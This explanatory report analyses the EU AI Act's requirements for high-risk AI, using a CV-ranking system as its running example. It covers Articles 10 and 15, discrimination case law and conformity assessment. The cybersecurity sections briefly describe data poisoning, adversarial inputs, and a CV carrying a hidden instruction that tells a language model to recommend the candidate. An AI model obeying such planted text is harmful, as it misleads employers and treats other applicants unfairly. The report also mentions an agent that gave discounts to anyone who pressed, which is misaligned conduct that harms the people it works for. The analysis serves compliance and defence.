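# Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and non-discrimination: the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI and how compliance can be shown

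## The four duties, who bears them and when they apply

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the first comprehensive AI law in the world. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets no rules for most. Its most demanding technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores people for loans or assists in robotic surgery.

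Companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market will have to make them accurate, robust and secure against attack. They will also have to control the quality of the data used to develop them, and look for and reduce bias that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these duties, such as a minimum share of correct answers or a maximum gap between results for men and women. Companies, auditors and regulators therefore have to work out what would count as proof of compliance.

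### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. The first is through the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count.

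The other route is through a list of sensitive uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces in full under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (welfare benefits, credit, life and health insurance, emergency calls), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each heading covers only the uses that the annex spells out. Under employment, for example, point 4(a) covers recruitment: targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

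Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. A provider can claim this exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no material influence on decisions, and if its job is one of these:

- to carry out a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of work that a human has already finished;
- to spot patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
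- to prepare the ground for someone else's assessment.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's work performance or reliability. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and must register the system.

Suppose a company sells employers a system that scores and ranks the applicants for a vacancy based on their CVs, and a recruiter then invites those at the top to interview. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the examples on its *Employment* page include almost exactly this product. The Commission treats it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Software that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable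 database gets the exemption, as does software that schedules interviews. A tool that helps candidates polish their own CVs falls outside the employment heading. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the draft guidelines, the company can't avoid the high-risk classification just by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service, because the product's intended purpose is also judged from the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

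### Provider and deployer

The firm in the example is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An employer that buys the ranking system and uses it is a deployer. The distinction matters because, as Freshfields points out, most of the Act's obligations fall on providers. An employer that commissions its own ranking system and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

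Many such products now use a language model from another company. The CV firm is still the provider and is responsible for the whole system, including parts it did not build and may not be able to inspect. The European Union tried to ease this burden in the Omnibus. A provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

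### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. In the CV system, the model turns an application and a job description into a score. The system includes the model and everything around it, such as the software that extracts text from a PDF, the rule that decides how many names the recruiter sees, and the screen that displays them. The duties apply to the whole system, so a good model does not help the firm much if the text-extraction software misreads scanned CVs.

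The Act distinguishes three kinds of data. Training data are used to fit the model's parameters. Validation data are used to choose the settings that training does not learn and to detect overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its examples and does badly on new ones. Testing data provide an independent check of the finished system before it goes on the market. If the firm holds 50,000 old applications, it might train on 35,000, tune on 5,000 and keep 10,000 for the test. If some of those 10,000 end up in the training set, the test will overstate the system's performance.

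Checking a system's output against the known answer has four possible outcomes. This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are suitable for the job.

| | Suitable applicants | Unsuitable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| System shortlists | 140 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) |
| System rejects | 60 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) |

The system is right about 860 people, so its accuracy is 86%, but even a system that rejected everybody would reach 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of unsuitable applicants the system shortlists, is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The system misses 60 of the 200 suitable people, or 30%. Its selection rate, the share of all applicants it shortlists, is 22%. The firm can calculate each of these figures separately for women and men, or for older and younger applicants. The system may make quite different errors for two groups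 even if its accuracy is the same for both.

The columns of the table pose a further difficulty in hiring, because an employer never learns how the people it turned away would have done the job. It has to use a stand-in for suitability, such as past recruiters' decisions, which may reflect those recruiters' prejudices.

### The duties on accuracy, security, data and bias

The requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Article 8 sets out the general obligation to meet them. Article 9 requires risk management, which *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes as a continuous process over the system's whole life. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, Article 12 requires automatic logs, Article 13 requires clear information for deployers, and Article 14 requires human oversight. Article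 10 contains the duties on data and bias, and Article 15 contains those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The provider must state the level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Robustness here means resilience to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve it. If a system continues to learn after sale, its provider must also eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. A CV-screening system that learned from each new hire would be an example, because it would mostly see how the people it had ranked highly turned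 out.

The cybersecurity duty requires a system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Article 15 lists several kinds of attack that only AI systems face, and requires measures against them where appropriate. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by planting fake records of successful hires. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the provider builds into the system. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model err, such as a CV with invisible text that raises its score. The article also covers confidentiality attacks, which are attempts to extract private information from a model, and flaws in the model itself.

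Most of Article 10 covers data governance. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider must manage its training, validation and testing data to suit the system's intended purpose. This includes tracking where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are meant to measure, and what is missing. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also fit the setting in which customers will use the system, so CVs from Dublin software companies would be a poor basis for ranking nurses in Warsaw.

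Two points in the same article cover bias. The provider must examine its datasets for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it finds. To do this for ethnic origin or health, a firm may need data that is strictly protected under EU privacy law. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which permits such use in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. Because the duty appears in an article about datasets, how far it applies to the rankings themselves is open to argument.

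All of these requirements are aims, and terms like "appropriate", "as resilient as possible" and "sufficiently representative" don't specify how much is enough. This makes some sense, since no single accuracy threshold could suit both a CV ranker and a medical device. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards with the technical detail. Until those are finished, the CV firm has to work out for itself what the aims require. On a reasonable reading, it should be able to show at least the following.

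- For accuracy and robustness, it needs test results on applications that played no part in training, the measure and level it declares to employers, and evidence of what happens when a CV has an odd layout, missing dates or a badly scanned page.
- For cybersecurity, it should have a record of the attacks it considered and tried, including hidden text in CVs and tampering with its hiring records, and of what it did about them.
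- Data governance calls for an account of where the old applications came from, who judged them and by what standard, and how closely they resemble the applicants its customers will receive.
- On bias, it has to show which groups it compared, what differences it found, what it changed as a result and whether the change worked.

### Dates and fines

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and a year later to the products in Annex I. The European Union postponed both dates in the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the CV ranker, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and Member States had been slow to set up the authorities and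 assessment arrangements, so compliance would have cost more than expected. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The law firm White & Case observes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the extension gives businesses more time without materially reducing the work.

The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If the CV firm sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly, all the duties apply. Whether routine retraining on fresh data counts as a significant change is hard to judge for a product like this one, and the Omnibus does not address the question directly. Systems intended for public authorities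 must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI safety sensor for an industrial press should therefore face much the same duties under machinery law. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply.

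Member States write the detailed penalty rules, within ceilings set by Article 99. A provider that fails to meet its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this limit to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies. If the CV firm is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €600,000. A software group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for the same failure.

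## What the wording of Articles 10 and 15 requires

Before the CV firm can prove that it meets Articles 10 and 15, someone has to settle what they mean. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over their interpretation, but it has had no occasion to rule because the duties only start to apply in December 2027. For now, lawyers have to work from the text, the neighbouring articles, the drafting history and the recitals, a preamble that explains the articles but isn't strictly binding. They can use these sources to rule out some readings, but not to derive a number, such as the share of suitable applicants the system is allowed to miss.

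*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Siemens, splits Articles 8 to 15 at every paragraph, point and modal verb, which gives 111 candidate requirements. The team dropped 24 that impose nothing on companies, such as permissions and tasks for the Commission. Four raters classed 27 of the remaining 87 as dealing with a risk specific to AI, 40 as process requirements and 20 as documentation requirements. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, concern process, but 11 of the 19 in Article 10 and six of the eight in Article 15 deal with AI-specific risks. An auditor can check much of the other articles by asking whether the firm did something or wrote it down, but for Articles 10 and 15 the auditor also has to examine the data and the system themselves.

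The raters were all AI engineers or researchers at one institution, and they agreed least about which requirements were AI-specific (a score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lawyers might classify the requirements differently. The team also derived a list of 40 risk sources from the text. The list has separate entries for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, but only one each for insufficient accuracy and lack of robustness. Most of the difficulty in interpreting Article 15 concerns its accuracy and robustness requirements.

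### How resilient a system must be

Article 15 words its requirements in three ways. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attack, with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks.

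Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the most detailed reading in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They treat Article 15(1) as the general principle and Article 15(4) as its application to robustness, so that an appropriate level of robustness is the highest one possible. Other articles soften this requirement. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows a balance between measures and accepts some residual risk. The CV firm therefore does not have to spend without limit on reading every stained scan, but it does have to reassess robustness as techniques improve, because the best level available in 2027 may not be the best in 2030.

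Nolte and colleagues also conclude that the duty is slightly stricter for robustness than for cybersecurity, since "as resilient as possible" seems to require more than "resilient". They reason that a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over other people's attacks. This argument is weaker, because the words "as possible" can limit a duty as easily as raise it, by allowing for some errors to get through. The plain "shall be resilient" has no such qualification until the next sentence mentions appropriate solutions. A firm that relied on this wording to test less thoroughly against attacks would be taking a considerable legal risk.

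### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues identify four general difficulties, the first of which is distinguishing robustness from cybersecurity. They do so by intention, placing accidents under paragraph 4 and deliberate attacks under paragraph 5. In machine-learning terms, paragraph 4 corresponds to non-adversarial robustness, which is the ability to handle noisy data and distribution shift, where data encountered in use differ from the training data. Paragraph 5 corresponds largely to adversarial robustness, or resistance to manipulated inputs and data. On this reading, Article 15 covers distribution shift, even though Schnitzer and colleagues found no explicit mention of it. Paragraph 4's reference to the environment in which the system operates supports that view.

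The split came from the Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021. An expert group appointed by the Commission had put resistance to attack under "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, but the draft moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still uses the older scheme.

The split also conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems or their users. That definition covers accidents as well as attacks. The conflict matters because both definitions can apply to the same duty. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as evidence of meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so far as the certificate covers them.

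Sorting problems by intention helps in drawing up a list of threats, but it is a poor way to organise defences. For example, two CVs may contain the same keywords in white text on a white background. One applicant added them to raise her score, while the other downloaded a template and never noticed the leftover text. The system scores both CVs too highly, and the firm can't tell from the files which is an attack and which is an accident. The same filter for invisible text deals with both.

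The line between paragraphs 4 and 5 is harder to draw when an insider acts deliberately. Suppose a recruiter at one of the firm's customers edits old candidate ratings to favour friends, and the firm later trains on those ratings. The edits are deliberate, so they fit paragraph 4 badly. But the recruiter had permission to use the records, so he is not obviously an "unauthorised third party" under paragraph 5. A court would probably say that he had no authority to falsify them. The firm can avoid the argument by listing insider tampering among its threats.

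### The list of attacks

Article 15(5) names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The list is open-ended, because the technical solutions must "include" measures against these things, and conditional, because they must do so "where appropriate". The measures should prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these problems. A firm that only tries to keep attacks out has therefore covered only prevention. It also needs a way to notice an attack and a plan for responding, such as withdrawing a ranking based on manipulated CVs.

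Unlike the other items on the list, "model flaws" are not a type of attack, and the term has no settled meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software a flaw is a coding mistake, whereas the other items exploit the normal behaviour of a model that works as designed. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as flaws that allow someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, which at least fits the paragraph's subject.

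They also propose a test for what makes a vulnerability AI-specific, which the Act does not define. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. The test sensibly covers a CV with a hidden instruction telling a language model to recommend the candidate, because a hand-written program would ignore the instruction. But it excludes invisible keywords added to a CV, because they would fool a simple keyword counter just as easily. Such keywords seem to be exactly what the paragraph means by an input designed to make the model err. The test is therefore more useful for finding vulnerabilities that the list omits than for ruling any out.

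Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether providers also have an implied duty to take organisational measures for security. It would be strange if they had no such duty for data poisoning, because the cheapest defence is often a rule about who may edit the training records. Article 26 does require deployers to take both kinds of measures to ensure that they use the system as instructed.

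### The system and the model

A second difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, whereas most machine-learning research studies models. A published method for making a model robust is little help in assessing the PDF reader that supplies its input or the ranking screen that displays its output. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring a provider to assess each component separately and then combine the results to judge the whole system. They rely on Article 15(5), which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as separate targets of attack.

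Separate checks help find the source of a fault, but combining their results can mislead. Suppose the text extractor reads 97% of CVs correctly and the model judges 90% of correctly extracted CVs correctly. If every misread CV leads to a wrong result, the system is right about 87% of the time. But if most of the misread CVs were scans of paper documents from older applicants, there would be a serious problem that the 87% figure doesn't show. The system might also do better than 87% if it passed unreadable CVs to a human. Only a test of the complete system would reveal either effect.

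The Act's definitions also support such a test. The Act defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. It defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation of "the AI system". The CV firm should therefore both test its components and run complete applications through the finished product.

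The provider of a high-risk system can't assume that the supplier of a language model has done this work. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act imposes a cybersecurity duty, but no explicit robustness duty, for the largest general-purpose models, those classed as posing systemic risk. It imposes neither duty for other general-purpose models. The robustness duty first arises when a provider builds the model into a high-risk system.

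### What counts as accuracy

The Act does not define accuracy either. In machine learning the word usually means the share of answers that are correct. Nolte and colleagues read it more broadly, as an aim that a provider can measure in several ways, because paragraph 3 refers to "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the plural. The provider chooses the metric. Nolte and colleagues add that Annex IV, on technical documentation, calls for at least two kinds of figure: overall accuracy for the intended purpose, and accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used.

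That choice affects robustness too, since researchers usually measure robustness as the loss of accuracy when conditions get worse. In the previous section's example of 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are suitable, the system shortlists 140 suitable and 80 unsuitable people from clean CVs. Suppose that from poor scans of the same CVs it shortlists only 40 suitable and 20 unsuitable people.

| Measure | Clean CVs | Poor scans |
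|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 86% | 82% |
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 70% | 20% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 64% | 67% |

The system is fairly robust by the first measure, no longer does its job by the second, and improves on bad scans by the third. All three are recognised metrics, and the wording of Article 15 does not single out the second. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could pick a flattering metric, which they call "robustness hacking" by analogy with research on how developers can do the same with measures of fairness. A provider can guard against this suspicion by fixing its metric before it sees the results and explaining why the metric suits the intended purpose. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to specify how providers should choose. The benchmarks that the Commission must encourage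 under Article 15(2) might also help.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness fit AI agents less well. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. Their opening example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees liked, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. These failures could not be traced to a single wrong answer. Similarly, if the CV firm sold an agent that searched for candidates, wrote to them and arranged interviews, a percentage of correct answers would be of little use to an employer. The broad reading of accuracy partly solves this problem, because the firm could declare the share of vacancies for which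 the agent completed the whole task properly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt think robustness comes closest to the real concern but remains hard to achieve for agents.

### Consistent performance and feedback loops

Article 15(1) requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. It uses "lifetime" elsewhere, and the two terms may be synonyms, or "lifecycle" may also include design and development. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An early prototype that ranks CVs badly therefore does not break the Act's rules. But because Article 15(1) requires systems to be "designed and developed" to perform consistently, a provider has to consider later performance while it is still building the product.

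For consistency, they suggest measuring the variance of a metric over time, or how far it strays from its average, with low variance indicating consistent performance. This is a reasonable start, but variance ignores the order of events. If the CV ranker's accuracy falls by one point each quarter from 86% to 80%, the standard deviation is two points. It is also two points if accuracy alternates between 81% and 85%, even though only the first system is getting steadily worse. A provider would therefore also need to report the trend and set a minimum level. It would also have to decide how much variation is harmless, because some is unavoidable whenever it retrains a model or draws a new sample.

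A system can contribute to its own steady decline. The feedback-loop rule in Article 15(4) applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, but feedback can also affect a frozen model. Once applicants learn what the CV firm's ranker rewards, they will rewrite their CVs to match, and the model will face applications unlike those it learned from. Nolte and colleagues argue that such effects still fall under the general duty in Article 15(1) if they reduce accuracy. Article 10 provides a second ground, since it requires providers to examine data for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" and does not limit this to systems that keep learning. A firm that retrains once a year on the people its customers hired would therefore be unwise to ignore feedback loops, even though its model does not change between updates.

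### What Article 10 asks of the data

Article 10(3) is stricter about some dataset qualities than others. In the European Commission's text, the allowance "to the best extent possible" most naturally covers only completeness and freedom from errors. Relevance is unqualified, and representativeness is qualified by the weaker word "sufficiently". All four criteria depend on the intended purpose. A provider may meet them with a combination of datasets, so the CV firm could add nursing applications from another source to a collection mostly from software companies.

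Paragraph 4 indicates that the data should represent the setting in which the provider intends customers to use the system, which for a ranker means the people likely to apply. If 90% of applicants for nursing jobs are women, a dataset with 90% women is representative in that sense, but it may still be too small for some purposes. Paragraph 3 separately requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups the system will assess. If 100 of the firm's 10,000 test applications come from people with a known disability, and 20 of those people are suitable, each suitable person the system misses changes the group's result by five percentage points. That is too coarse to support a conclusion, so the firm would need more applications from this group than a representative sample contains.

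Whether data are free from errors depends on what they are meant to measure. If a prejudiced recruiter rejected an applicant, the file may record the decision correctly but be wrong as a measure of the applicant's suitability. Article 10(2)(d) requires providers to set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". An auditor can challenge a provider's claim that past decisions represent suitability, while a provider that says they represent only what recruiters did has to explain why employers should want a system that repeats those decisions.

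Article 10(2)(f) requires a firm to examine its data for bias, and point (g) requires it to take measures against any it finds. The Act doesn't define bias, but point (f) covers only biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. A dataset that overrepresents applicants with long CVs is statistically biased, but the firm has to act only if the imbalance is likely to cause one of those harms.

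Both points concern data governance practices, and neither requires the rankings to come out equal. Schnitzer and colleagues' list of risk sources supports this reading, since it traces "harmful data bias" to Article 10 but "harmful model bias" to Article 13, which requires the provider to give deployers information. Still, it would be hard to examine the data properly without looking at results. Testing data exist to show how the system performs, and Annex IV calls for accuracy figures by group. If those figures show that the ranker misses far more suitable women than men, the firm can hardly claim to have found no possible bias. The better reading is that the outputs are evidence of bias, which the firm must investigate, although Article 10 sets no target for them.

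### Bias and unlawful discrimination

A provider has to look outside the AI Act to know which biases could lead to prohibited discrimination. EU equality directives protect people at work, including in selection criteria and recruitment, from discrimination on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The employer normally has to answer a claim, even if it bought the ranking system from someone else.

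Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. An employer can't defend it by showing that it was good for business, though the law has specific exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements and some justified differences by age. It can occur even when the characteristic doesn't appear in the data. In *Dekker* (1990) the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A ranker that learned to deduct points for the words "maternity leave" would run a serious risk of direct discrimination for the same reason.

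Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. In the leading case, *Bilka* (1986), a German department store gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. Karin Weber von Hartz had worked there for 15 years, the last few of them part-time, and was refused the pension. She argued that the rule hurt women, who were more likely to work part-time because of family duties. The Court held that a rule excluding far more women than men is unlawful unless the employer can show objective reasons unrelated to sex. The measure must meet a real need of the business, and be suitable and necessary for meeting it. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court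 left it to the German courts to decide whether that justified the rule.

Suppose the CV ranker gives points for unbroken employment, and an employer using it shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. The employer would have to justify the criterion, but the gap alone does not make it unlawful. The criterion is lawful if the employer can identify the need it serves, show that unbroken employment predicts whether applicants will meet that need, and explain why something less harmful, such as total years of relevant experience, would not work as well. Otherwise it is unlawful, even if the training data were complete, accurate and perfectly representative of applicants.

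The Court has set no fixed percentage at which a gap becomes suspect. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999) it considered a British rule on unfair dismissal that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy. It thought this difference did not, on its face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could satisfy the rule, but added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for a long time. The later directives refer to a "particular disadvantage" and do not require statistics.

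Bias and discrimination therefore overlap but are not the same, and neither body of law requires a provider to equalise outcomes. In *Bilka* the Court said that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around the difficulties of people with family responsibilities. Equalising outcomes can even be illegal. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in areas where women were underrepresented. Later cases allowed preferences that leave room to consider each candidate individually. If the CV firm added points to every woman's score until the selection rates matched, its customers could face claims from the men who lost their places. Removing the points for unbroken employment, or finding a better measure of experience, carries much less legal risk.

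### Whether the law should reach outcomes

Gardhouse and colleagues examined whether the Act addresses the fairness of decisions that AI agents make, and found it lacking. A similar complaint applies to a CV ranker. A provider can examine its datasets, document the examination, take some measure that it considers appropriate, and still sell a product that rejects suitable people from one group far more often than from another. Discrimination law may not remedy the problem later, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. Often only the provider has results for thousands of applicants across many employers, and the applicant would not normally sue the provider.

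The case for leaving outcomes to discrimination law rests on the justification test, because whether a criterion is necessary depends on the job and the employer. A rule that favours applicants who can lift heavy loads may be justified for a warehouse but not for a call centre, and a provider that sells to both can't justify the rule for either in advance. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues more broadly that no single statistical test can replace the judgment of EU courts, because they assess discrimination in context and without fixed thresholds. A numerical limit in the AI Act would also force a choice between measures of fairness that can conflict.

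The second position describes current law better, and it is right that a provider can't decide alone whether a difference is justified. It does not answer the point about who holds the evidence, which court rulings already partly address. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not understand how their pay was set. Once the figures showed that women earned less on average, the Court required the employer to prove that the pay system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a software developer who had been rejected twice without an interview wanted to know whom the company had hired. The Court gave her no right to the information, but said that a complete refusal to disclose it could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that can't explain its CV ranker is badly placed in such a dispute, so it has good reason to demand results by group from the provider before it buys,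 along with an account of which criteria produce the differences.

### Guidance from the Commission

The European Commission could settle several of these questions without waiting for a court. According to its *Article 96* page, the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, taking account of the state of the art and relevant harmonised standards. The article sets no deadline for these guidelines. Its only date, 1 August 2027, is for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law.

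The Commission planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements in 2026 (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Act, told Member States that it would deal with classification and obligations separately (MLex, *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*). The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). By early December 2026 the Commission appears to have published no compliance guidance, in draft or final form.

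The Commission's most recent step is a consultation, open until 15 January 2027, on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out under Article 27 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The template comes with a draft note on how these assessments relate to providers' obligations, but it does not replace guidelines on Articles 10 and 15. Even final guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice, although a firm that had followed them would be much better placed to defend its choices.

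## Standards, certificates and company documents

The CV firm will have to show in writing that its product meets the requirements before selling it under the new rules, whatever guidance the European Commission eventually issues. It does this through a conformity assessment, a procedure that EU legislators took from product safety law. Since 1985, that law has set broad aims for products and left the technical details to standards, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

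### Who checks the system

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For seven of the eight headings in Annex III, including employment, the provider assesses its own product, a procedure called internal control. The CV firm would have to take five steps to complete this procedure and the formalities that follow it.

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. Such a system consists of the firm's written policies and procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its products.
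2. It examines the technical documentation and judges whether the CV ranker meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years.
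5. It adds the CE mark, familiar from toys and kettles, which software can display on screen, and registers the ranker in an EU database.

No outsider has to review any of this before the sale. An employer who sees the CE mark on the ranker's login page learns only that the firm has declared its product compliant. The declaration still offers some assurance, because the firm risks a fine if the declaration is wrong, and authorities can later demand the documentation and the data behind it.

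Biometric systems, such as face recognition, can take a stricter route through a notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has authorised to assess products. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can get access to the model. A biometrics provider may choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can write as a substitute. Neither exists yet for Articles 9 to 15, so every such provider would currently need an outside assessment.

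AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that the product law already requires. The assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment.

Most Annex III systems do not need outside assessment. The reason given in Recital 125 is that product certifiers have limited experience with this kind of risk, so self-assessment is suitable for at least an initial phase. The point about certifiers is fair, but it means that a hiring tool used on thousands of people gets less scrutiny before sale than many medical devices.

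### The technical documentation

Under internal control, showing compliance depends almost entirely on the technical documentation, and Annex IV sets out what it must contain. The CV firm must describe what the ranker is for, how its parts fit together, which ready-made components it uses and what the model optimises. It must explain its main design choices, including any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements. It must also document the steps Article 10 requires for the data, from collecting the old applications to cleaning them.

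Under Annex IV, the firm must also describe its validation and testing procedures and its metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must explain why its metrics suit the product, describe its cybersecurity measures and list the harmonised standards it applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements by other means. Small companies may use a simplified form.

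A careful reader can learn a lot from such a file. If the signed test report is dated after the declaration of conformity, for instance, the firm declared its product compliant before it had the results. The file is much less useful for finding what the firm left out. Suppose the report gives an accuracy of 86% on 10,000 test applications. A reader can check the arithmetic, but would need access to the data to tell whether 2,000 of those applications were also in the training set.

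The documentation also affects whether the firm needs a new conformity assessment when it later changes the system. The Act requires one after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. A firm that intends to retrain its ranker every year should therefore describe the retraining, and the tests that follow it, in the original documentation.

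### The presumption of conformity

A system that complies with a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission says this shifts the burden to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The provider must still show that its product complies with the standard. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only the requirements listed there.

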